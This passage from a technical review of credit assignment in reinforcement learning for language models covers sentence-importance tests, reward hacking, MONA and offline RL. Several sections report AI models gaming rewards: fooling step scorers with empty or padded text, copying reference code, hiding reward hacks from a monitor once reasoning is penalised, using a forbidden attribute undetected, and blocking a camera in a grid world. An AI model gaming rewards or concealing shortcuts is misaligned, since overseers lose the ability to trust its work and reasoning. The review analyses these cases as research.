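Inconsistent terminology makes existing work hard to find, so sentence-level evaluation looks less studied than it is. *DPO Meets PPO*, for example, uses "sentence-level" for a score of the whole response. This usage may come from machine translation, where a response was often a single sentence. In Zhang's tables, GiGPO assigns credit by "step" and Turn-PPO by "turn", although both assign it to an agent's action. Turn-PPO also treats a turn as a "macro action", a term that can refer to any run of tokens treated as one choice. A search for "sentence-level reward" can therefore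 return papers about whole responses and miss papers about steps of reasoning.

### Was there enough demand?

Rewarding models for their final answers has worked well, which probably reduced the demand for sentence-level scores. Zhang argues that giving every token the same credit works reasonably well for reasoning, because a solution contains few critical decisions, but less well for agents.

Much of the research on finer-grained credit assignment concerns agents. Of the 69 surveyed papers, 40 deal wholly or partly with single agents, 23 with reasoning and 6 with several agents working together. An agent's text already divides into turns, so researchers have less reason to look for sentence boundaries. This explanation is an inference, though it fits the counts.

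### What a sound test would measure

A sentence's value depends on what the model writes next, so judging it alone isn't enough. A sound test replaces the sentence, lets the model regenerate the rest and compares the outcomes. For a sentence $c$ and an alternative $c'$, the effect is

$$\Delta(c) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{text so far}, c] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{text so far}, c']$$

Zhang shows that the average difference between such runs is an unbiased estimate, provided that the tester returns to the same state before each version and uses the same policy and scoring method afterwards. The tester must also say where the alternatives come from, because this choice changes what the test measures.

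If the policy writes the alternatives freely, $\Delta(c)$ is the sentence's advantage. In the earlier example of a weaker model, the chance of success fell from 0.6 to 0.1 after "At 2 dollars each that is 62 dollars", an effect of −0.5. But some freely written alternatives would contain the same mistake in different words. Suppose the model makes that mistake 40% of the time. Its chance of success after the other sentences must then be 0.93, because

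$$0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.93 \approx 0.6$$

The mistake has an effect of −0.83 when compared only with sentences that mean something different. Both figures are correct, but a policy gradient requires the first. The second measures how much the content of the sentence matters.

### Which sentences of reasoning matter most?

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this kind of test to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose 10 competition maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences. For every sentence $S_i$, the researchers generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, with a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. They then measured

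$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of final answers with the original sentence, and $p(A')$ is the distribution with a replacement. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements with a sufficiently different meaning.

The most influential sentences, which the researchers call thought anchors, set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. Calculations were the most common type, at 33% of sentences, but had less influence. When the researchers instead interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once, calculations caused the largest shifts in its answer. The rankings differ because a plan often determines which calculations follow. The model usually redoes a calculation that is removed, but without the plan it may never reach that calculation.

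One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three. The model's expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal first, and expected accuracy rose sharply because this method leads to the correct answer of 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately didn't reveal the importance of sentence 13, because the model hadn't done the calculation yet.

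The importance score can't serve directly as a reward because it is never negative. If there are two possible answers, a sentence that raises the chance of the right one from 50% to 90% gets the same score as one that lowers it from 50% to 10%. Training requires the signed difference in success rate, which can be calculated from the same continuations. With 100 continuations on each side of the comparison and a success rate near 50%, that difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the effects of most sentences would be hard to detect.

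Regenerating the text from every sentence also takes a lot of computation. The average response had 4,208 tokens. If each continuation is as long as the text it replaces, 100 continuations from every sentence come to about 30 million tokens, or 7,000 times the length of the response. Bogdan and colleagues also tried two methods based on attention that need less computation. One looked for sentences on which certain parts of the network concentrate, and the other blocked attention to a sentence and measured how later predictions changed. Their correlations with the regeneration results were 0.22 and 0.20, too weak for either method to replace regeneration.

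### Plans or calculations?

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, reached nearly the opposite ranking. They masked parts of a finished solution, measured how much the probability of its answer fell, and gave larger updates to the parts whose masking lowered it most. Their method ranked calculations above connecting phrases such as "Let me think". On grade-school maths, it improved three models more than equal credit did, and reversing the weights made results worse.

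The two rankings are compatible because the tests measure different things. Masking shows which parts of the existing text support the answer, while regeneration shows which sentences changed the answer the model reached. It is less clear which ranking is better for training. Zhang describes HICRA, a method that gives extra credit to planning tokens and also beat uniform credit. Training can apparently benefit from emphasising either plans or calculations, and comparing the two directly would require the same model, problems and compute.

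*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to use regeneration in training with less compute. When an answer fails, the model flags a step as wrong and writes several new endings from that point. Training on their rewards consistently beat GRPO and a version that restarted from random steps. For training, it may be enough to find one sentence that the model can improve, without measuring every sentence.

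### Replacing sentences outside mathematics

Removing a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its idea. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario that tempts them to commit blackmail. When the researchers removed a sentence, the models often expressed the same idea later. The ordinary importance measure gave all types of sentence about the same score. Planning sentences stood out only when the researchers excluded continuations in which the idea returned.

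The source of the replacement also matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the reasoning. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other contexts had average effects near zero. Sentences the model generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. A benchmark that swaps in handwritten sentences could therefore badly underestimate a sentence's effect.

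In another experiment, they measured signed effects in a task without a correct answer. An 8-billion-parameter model decided whether to interview job candidates. For each version of a CV, the researchers generated 500 responses and continued each response once from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences and calculated how much each group changed the chance of a "yes":

$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\big[\,p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})\,\big]$$

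Sentences that called the candidate overqualified, for example, pushed the model towards "no". Grouping makes the test practical because it averages over many responses instead of sampling each sentence 100 times. The same design could work for essays, with a judge's score in place of "yes", and could provide the missing benchmark for sentence reward models. The results would still depend on how accurately the judge scores whole essays.

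Existing text can't always replace this kind of experiment, because Zhang's proof about stored records also applies to sentences that people wrote. Suppose a support technician can see a warning light that the chat log doesn't mention. The technician tells customers to restart the router if the light is on and to replace a cable if it is off, and the advice always works. The log doesn't show whether either piece of advice would have worked for the customers who received the other, so no reward model could learn from the log alone which sentence deserves more credit.

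## How does the unit of reward affect reward hacking and honest reasoning?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the developers wouldn't want. Suppose a model answers the pen question with "There are 3 × 12 = 34 pens. At 2 dollars each that is 72 dollars." A verifier that checks only the final number gives this response a reward of 1, although both sentences are wrong. A scorer that scores every sentence could catch these errors, but it may also reward text that doesn't help solve the problem. A policy rewarded for true sentences could write dozens like "A box holds 12 pens" and "Each pen has a price" and never work out the total.

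### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured two kinds of error on grade-school maths problems. The final-answer error is the share of problems the model answered incorrectly. The reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems where human annotators found at least one wrong step in the model's solution.

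The model had 70 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning here meant sampling many solutions or steps, keeping the best and training the model to imitate them. In the test, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

| Training | Picked by | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
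| Imitation of human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models in the first two rows made final-answer errors at similar rates, but the one trained only on final answers used faulty reasoning more often. In one solution, it got the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

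The outcome reward model learned only from whether final answers were right, yet training on its scores cut the reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%. Its judgements of steps matched human step labels 85% of the time but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

The last two rows come closest to testing granularity. The outcome reward model chose among whole solutions and the process reward model chose one step at a time, but their errors were nearly the same. Access to the reasoning apparently mattered more than how much of it the model scored at once.

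The reasoning error rates are uncertain, though, because annotators often disagreed. If we count only solutions in which both annotators found an error, the drop from 12.4% to 5.5% becomes a slight rise, from 2.1% to 2.6%. Mathematics is also a mild test, since bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expect a larger problem where bad behaviour improves the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

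### When a final reward favours sound reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defends final-answer rewards on the grounds that correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often. The REINFORCE arithmetic shows when this works. On average, a line of reasoning gets a weight equal to its chance of success minus the average chance. Suppose half of a model's solutions use sound reasoning and half use something else, with these invented success rates:

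| Alternative to sound reasoning | Sound succeeds | Alternative succeeds | Weight on sound | Weight on alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, numerical answer | 90% | 20% | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| Faulty reasoning, yes-or-no answer | 90% | 50% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| A shortcut that fools the verifier | 90% | 100% | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Training discourages faulty reasoning in the first two cases but encourages the shortcut in the third. The paper acknowledges such exceptions, for example when a bias from pretraining happens to produce the right answer.

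The starting model also affects whether training finds the correct reasoning steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that rewarding only the final answer can teach a model the correct steps if the problem meets certain conditions. With a poor starting model, however, correct steps may not lead to correct answers often enough, and training may settle on a worse solution.

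*Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve. When every honest attempt fails, a copied program may be the only one in its group with a positive reward, and dividing by the standard deviation then gives it a large advantage. The developers switched to a stronger model, but it still left the hardest operations unchanged, so they added stricter checks.

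*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that use tools and found exploits in 13.9% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards, and 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The two share a base model but differ in the rest of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

### Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer

A model can also write reasoning that plays no part in its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut the reasoning off after each token and forced the model to answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability that it gives its eventual answer after the first $k$ of $T$ reasoning tokens. The causal importance of the reasoning is

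$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. If a model gives "72" a probability of 95% throughout, the score is zero, however sensible the reasoning looks.

A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is clear enough for someone else to follow. The researchers delete the answer from the text, and another model predicts it with and without seeing the question. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two predictions match.

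One study trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks, using final-answer rewards. The causal importance of the model's reasoning (how much it affected the answer) fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency (whether it was enough to determine the answer) fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well, and the final reward couldn't improve reasoning that the model didn't need. Such reasoning isn't necessarily deceptive, but a reader can't rely on it to check the answer.

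Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to train briefly on good worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The second was to add the two measures to the reward, which improved both measures and kept accuracy the same. Each measure gives one number for the whole chain of reasoning, so the second remedy doesn't require a separate score for each step.

### Why DeepSeek avoided process reward models

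DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the R1 project and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the company's reasons. DeepSeek found it hard to define steps in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also wrote that a learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained.

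The first two objections concern steps, but the risk of hacking applies to any learned scorer. DeepSeek used no neural reward model for R1-Zero because of this risk. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a policy that exploited a helpfulness reward model, gaining reward while getting worse at complex reasoning. PRIME partly addresses the retraining objection by updating its token scorer in every round using the verifier's marks.

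### What happens when a policy trains against a step scorer

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME competition problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. With Skywork's process reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

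The Qwen scorer looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest step score. A response with no mathematical claims has no wrong steps, so it gets the maximum reward.

The Skywork case was less obvious. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had a language model rephrase the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it and 0.472 after rephrasing. Style therefore accounted for

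$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} \approx 43\%$$

of the gain. Yet rephrasing ordinary solutions had barely changed this type of scorer's output. A scorer can pass a test on ordinary text and still fail on text that a policy has optimised against it.

These experiments show how badly a step scorer can fail as the only reward, but they don't show that smaller units cause hacking, because Tiwari and colleagues combined the step scores into one number per response. The problems were also far too hard for the policy, so it had few ways to increase its reward honestly, much as in the *Kevin* project.

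Other exploits depend on how the trainer combines the scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward with 60% of the weight on a verdict on the solution and 40% on the average step score. The policy learned to write more and more steps. Suppose the three sentences of a failed pen answer score 1, 0 and 0. Their average contributes 0.13 to the reward. Adding seven trivial but true sentences raises this to 0.32 without fixing the answer. Under another method in the same study, which had no penalty related to the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into one step.

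A model can also raise its process reward by repeating itself. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to judge responses and earned a process reward when its criticisms resembled those of human reviewers. Late in training it repeated identical criticisms, so its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The developers changed the scoring prompt to check for repetition.

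Using step scores to choose training examples may be safer than maximising the scores. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) keep correct responses whose steps score well and incorrect responses whose steps score badly. The policy then learns from the reward for the final answer, but rarely from a correct answer with bad reasoning. This improved accuracy and the quality of reasoning, whereas training directly on step scores was unstable.

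### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

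Features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, even though open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. Tracking only those terms would have suggested that hacking had dropped by more than half. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80.

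The model probably left out admissions of hacking because the penalty depended on what it wrote about a shortcut, while the shortcut could still earn the reward for the result. In a comparable run where the scorer could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports this explanation. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

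Applying the penalty to smaller units probably wouldn't help, because penalizing exactly the tokens that admit to a shortcut would give the model an even clearer signal to omit them. This is an inference, since the two runs differed in whether the scorer had access to the reasoning, not in the size of the unit it scored.

The result doesn't show that rewarding the sentences of a final answer is harmful. The user receives those sentences, so replacing "62 dollars" with "72 dollars" improves the answer, whereas removing an admission from the reasoning leaves the shortcut in place. Sentence rewards in answers have other risks, such as the narrower coverage Wang, Yang and colleagues found when they rewarded supported claims too strictly.

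### MONA: no reward from later steps

Some hacks require several steps, each of which looks acceptable. An agent might first write easy tests and then write poor code that passes them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to prevent this by changing which rewards each step learns from. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits step $i$ with its own reward and all later ones, whereas MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) stops at the current step:

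$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^{\,j-i} r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer considers promising. It gets no extra reward for writing easy tests when its code later passes them.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same step rewards for both:

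- **Writing tests, then code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a solution. A language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they were thorough. The solution's reward depended on passing them. Under ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests and poor code, and earned high rewards. The MONA model earned less but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
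- **Reviewing loans.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The data were constructed so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. MONA scored about as well as is possible without that information, and the change didn't affect it.
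- **Pushing boxes.** In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. With a long planning horizon, it learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

Ordinary training failed in all three cases even though it included rewards at intermediate steps. Step rewards therefore don't remove the incentive for multi-step hacks if later rewards still count towards earlier steps.

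Whether MONA prevents hacking also depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, hacking returned when a frozen model finished the task and its result was used as the approval, because the first step could again earn reward by influencing a later decision. VinePPO and automatic step labels also evaluate steps by sampling what happens next. This makes credit assignment more accurate, but it preserves the incentive that MONA is designed to remove.

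Almost by definition, MONA earns less of the measured reward than ordinary training. It also won't discover good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. In the grid world, the fully short-sighted agent was also less reliable when the overseer's judgement was very noisy, although a somewhat longer planning horizon restored good performance without hacking. In January 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

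MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that returns the expected test results. The overseer has to catch these hacks within the step, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately.

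## Why do offline methods from robot control carry over poorly?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed store of past experience. Researchers developed much of it for robots. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that acting in the real world can be costly and dangerous, whereas developers need to collect a dataset only once. The standard tests use simulated robots whose state is a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, so similar states keep coming up. In the walking tests, the robot also gets a reward at every step. Small networks are enough for these tests. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) used two layers of 256 units in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* and made a million updates in under 20 minutes on one graphics card.

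A language model has billions of weights, its state is the whole text so far, and its reward usually comes at the end. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) cites two evaluations on dialogue tasks in which offline reinforcement learning did not reliably beat supervised fine-tuning, which only imitates the stored text.

### The values of actions nobody tried

Most offline methods for robots learn a function $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The data consist of single steps, each with a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Classic Q-learning moves each estimate towards the target

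$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The maximum lets the learner improve on its data because it assumes the best next action rather than the recorded one. But it also covers actions that were never tried in $s'$. The network can only extrapolate their values, and the maximum tends to select overestimates. A robot that could act would try an overestimated action, fail and correct the estimate. With only stored data, the error remains, and later backups carry it into the estimates for earlier states.

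Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, lowers the estimates for actions that the data don't support. One version minimises

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}\, Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big]$$

The second term is the ordinary Q-learning error. The first is a penalty, equal to a soft maximum of the action values in a state minus the average value of the stored actions. Suppose a state has three actions. The data contain two of them equally often, both with a value of 1, and the network estimates 3 for the third. The soft maximum is 3.24, so the penalty is 3.24 − 1 = 2.24. Reducing it lowers the third value and raises the other two. Kumar and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is at most its true value.

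Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov and colleagues, never evaluates an unseen action. It learns a second function $V(s)$ and minimises two losses over the stored steps:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big], \qquad L_Q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the stored actions. A higher $\tau$ gives more weight to actions that did better than $V$, which moves $V$ towards the value of the best stored action. For example, if half the stored actions in a state have a value of 0 and half have a value of 1, $V$ equals $\tau$.

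The policy then imitates the stored actions, weighting each by $\exp(\beta(Q - V))$. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $\beta = 10$, the good action in this example gets a weight of 2.7 and the bad one 0.0001. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that an offline learner can improve without maximising over unsupported actions.

### Stitching

Suppose a robot ant has to cross a maze. One stored walk goes from the start to a junction and then into a dead end. Another begins elsewhere, passes the same junction and reaches the goal. No stored walk leads from the start to the goal, but the junction gets a high value from the second walk, and later backups pass this value to the first walk's steps before the junction. The learned policy can therefore follow the first walk to the junction and the second from there, which researchers call stitching.

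Stitching requires repeated backups. Kostrikov and colleagues compared CQL and IQL with a one-step method, which estimates how well the policy that produced the data performs and then improves that policy once. The table shows each method's average scores over nine walking datasets and the four datasets from medium and large ant mazes. A score of 100 means expert performance on the walking tasks and success on every attempt in the mazes.

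| Method | Walking | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 51.9 | 0.0 |
| One-step method | 76.1 | 0.1 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 36.4 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 57.1 |

The walking data include many nearly optimal trajectories, so one step of policy improvement is enough. The maze data contain few or none, and only methods that can combine parts of different trajectories make progress.

### The reward is thousands of tokens away

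A one-step backup updates a state's value estimate using only the state right after it. When the pen answer gets its final 0, the first backup changes the estimate for the last token, and the next can pass that change to the token before. In a 1,000-token response, the signal needs 1,000 such backups to reach the start, and each estimate along the way can add error.

The best evidence on late rewards comes from online training with PPO. With the usual $\lambda = 0.95$ in generalized advantage estimation, the final reward keeps 0.6% of its weight 100 tokens back and almost none 1,000 tokens back. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) traces this default to simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine and to Atari video games. In those tasks, many rewards add up along the way and their total varies a lot, so reducing the noise is worth some bias. A one-step backup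 corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, which is even more extreme.

When Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary PPO, its answers became much shorter and its scores fell. Besides the fading reward, they found a second cause in how the value network is initialized. Trainers commonly start it as a copy of a reward model, which tends to give unfinished text low scores. Its estimates then rise as the text gets longer, whatever the text contains, and these increases add up to a positive bias that is largest for early tokens. They argue that this bias pushes the model towards short answers.

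Their method, VC-PPO, makes two repairs:

- **Value pretraining.** Before reinforcement learning starts, the value network learns to predict the final rewards of responses from a frozen policy.
- **Separate settings for $\lambda$.** The value network trains with $\lambda = 1$, so its target is the actual final reward. The policy's advantages still use 0.95 or a similar value, which keeps their noise down.

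With a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response, ordinary PPO scored 5.6 on AIME problems, GRPO scored 35.8 and VC-PPO scored 41.9. The paper's summary reports an improvement from 5.6 to 49.0, but the 49.0 comes from a run with a 16,000-token limit, at which GRPO scored 38.9.

The policy did best with $\lambda = 0.99$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ for the policy too lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.4. Ahmadian and colleagues had found the opposite in chat, where lowering $\lambda$ from 1 always hurt. The results probably differ because a lower $\lambda$ helps only if the value estimates are good, which the two repairs were meant to ensure.

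### Text never returns to the same state

The ant could stitch two walks together because both passed through the same junction. Once two texts diverge, they never reach the same state again, because the state includes the whole history. Any complete response that a learner can assemble from stored steps alone is therefore already in the data. If the network did not generalize between prefixes, it could find the best stored response to a prompt but could not combine two of them.

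Stitching in text therefore depends on generalisation. Suppose one stored answer begins "There are 3 × 12 = 36 pens" and then goes wrong, while another begins "Three boxes hold 36 pens" and reaches 72. A good network should give both openings a high value because they mean the same thing, so that the first answer's opening gets credit for the second answer's success. If the network treats the two openings as unrelated, that credit doesn't transfer. If it treats different statements as equivalent, such as "36 pens" and "34 pens", it transfers the wrong value.

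Generalisation of this kind does sometimes work. Hong and colleagues trained models on 100,000 games of Twenty Questions, in which a player loses a point for each question that isn't the right guess. The stored games averaged −17.3, as did a model trained to imitate them. An earlier offline value method, ILQL, reached −14.2, and their own method reached −13.1. We can't tell from the scores whether these gains came from stitching, from favouring the better questions in the data, or both.

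### Fifty thousand possible actions

Q-learning relies on the highest estimated value among the available actions, and this maximum becomes less reliable as the number of actions grows. Suppose every action in a state has a true value of 0.5, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 10 estimates is then about 0.65 on average, and the highest of 50,000 is about 0.92. Real errors are correlated, which reduces the effect, but a stored text contains only one next token per prefix, so the network has to guess the values of all the others.

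Moving a robot arm 10.1 centimetres usually has nearly the same result as moving it 10, so one stored action provides information about similar actions. A stored response from a language model provides less information about similar responses, because changing "72" to "62" can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The number of possible actions alone can't explain why offline methods carry over poorly, since a robot arm has infinitely many.

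A fixed vocabulary also makes CQL's penalty easier to compute. The penalty sums over all actions, and a language model can compute this sum exactly because it already scores every token. In robot control, CQL has to estimate the sum from samples, and Kumar and colleagues found these estimates noisy for a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom.

The maximum causes a further problem in text. After "At 2 dollars each that is 62", the best possible continuation is a correction such as "no, 72 dollars", which earns the full reward of 1. If the maximum is taken over all continuations and there is no discounting, "62" and "72" both have a value of 1, so the estimates don't reflect the mistake. Restricting the maximum to continuations that resemble the data avoids this if such corrections are rare in the data. PPO's value network avoids the problem because it estimates what the current policy will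 do next, and that policy seldom recovers from "62".

### Values do not fit a network that predicts words

Hong and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle is that pretraining teaches a language model to output probabilities, while Q-learning requires it to output expected rewards. Developers therefore usually attach a new output layer with random weights. This layer can use the network's internal representation of the text, but not what the old output layer had learned about which token should come next.

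The pretrained output layer can't be used unchanged to predict values. If a model gives one token a probability of 98% and another 1%, their raw scores differ by 4.6, but with a final reward of 0 or 1, their values can differ by at most 1. Adding the same number to every raw score also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so pretraining doesn't tie the scores to any scale of reward.

Part of CQL fits pretraining much better. For a prefix with one stored next token $a$, its penalty is

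$$\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a') - Q(s,a) = -\log \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

This is exactly the loss for predicting the next token, with $Q$ in place of the raw scores. The conflict comes from the squared error, which requires the same numbers to match expected rewards. Its targets also keep changing because they depend on the network's own estimates. Hong and colleagues cite research attributing the instability of value learning in large networks to these changing targets.

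Their alternative, Q-SFT, trains the model's token probabilities $p(a \mid s)$ to serve as cautious value estimates. It computes a target

$$w = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{p(a' \mid s')}{\pi_\beta(a' \mid s')}$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is a model that imitates the data. The usual loss for predicting the stored token then gets weight $w$, and the remaining $1 - w$ goes in equal parts to all other tokens. If $w = 1$, this is ordinary imitation. If $w = 0.3$, the stored token gets only 30% of the weight. With total rewards between 0 and 1, the method provably learns probabilities between $Q^*(s,a)\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ for all actions whose value isn't negligible, where $Q^*$ is the value under the best policy.

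If the diagnosis is right, Q-SFT should do better mainly when it starts from a pretrained model, and the results partly fit. Across six types of household task in ALFWorld, a pretrained vision-language model averaged a success rate of 13.7% after imitation, 9.5% after ILQL and 22.0% after Q-SFT. In Twenty Questions with only a tenth of the data, Q-SFT had a large lead over ILQL with the bigger pretrained models, of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. In the word game Wordle, both methods started from random weights and scored almost the same (−2.11 for Q-SFT and −2.08 for ILQL). But Q-SFT also scored higher than ILQL at chess when starting from random weights (0.15 against 0.09), so its advantage can't come only from pretraining.

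### Memory, and the price of new data

IQL uses two Q networks, a slowly updated copy of each, a value network and a policy. For a simulated robot, each of these six networks has on the order of 100,000 parameters. If each were a 7-billion-parameter language model, the six would take 84 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, before counting the extra memory for training.

Good design can reduce this overhead. In *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models*, Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024) used a single network with separate outputs for the policy and the Q values. They scaled it to a billion parameters, trained it on 132 control tasks and beat strong imitation baselines. VETTA's value network for language agents needed only 2 of the model's 28 layers.

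Springenberg and colleagues' result also shows that offline value learning can work with large networks, although they cite an earlier study in which CQL did not benefit from larger models of up to 200 million parameters. Their network predicts how likely each range of values is, so it learns values by classification and, like Q-SFT, avoids squared-error regression. They also added an imitation term to keep the policy close to the data, and found that this was the only addition needed for stable training.

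A simpler reason offline methods have had less success with language models is that developers need them less. A language model can write thousands of new answers overnight, and a wrong answer to a maths problem does no harm. The learner can therefore test its overestimates by trying the answers it rates too highly, which removes the main difficulty that CQL and IQL address. Springenberg and colleagues note that online reinforcement learning is common for language models but "prohibitively expensive in real-world settings". The essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* points out that most real-world successes of reinforcement learning, including those with language models, have used on-policy algorithms. That record may reflect where developers put their effort as well as which methods work. The advantage of generating new answers is smaller for agents that talk to people or take actions they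 can't undo.

### Robots have late rewards too

Many robot tasks also have sparse rewards. In the Franka Kitchen benchmark, a robot arm must complete several jobs in a row, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle, and gets a reward only when it finishes a job. If late rewards alone made offline value methods fail, these methods should fail on this benchmark too.

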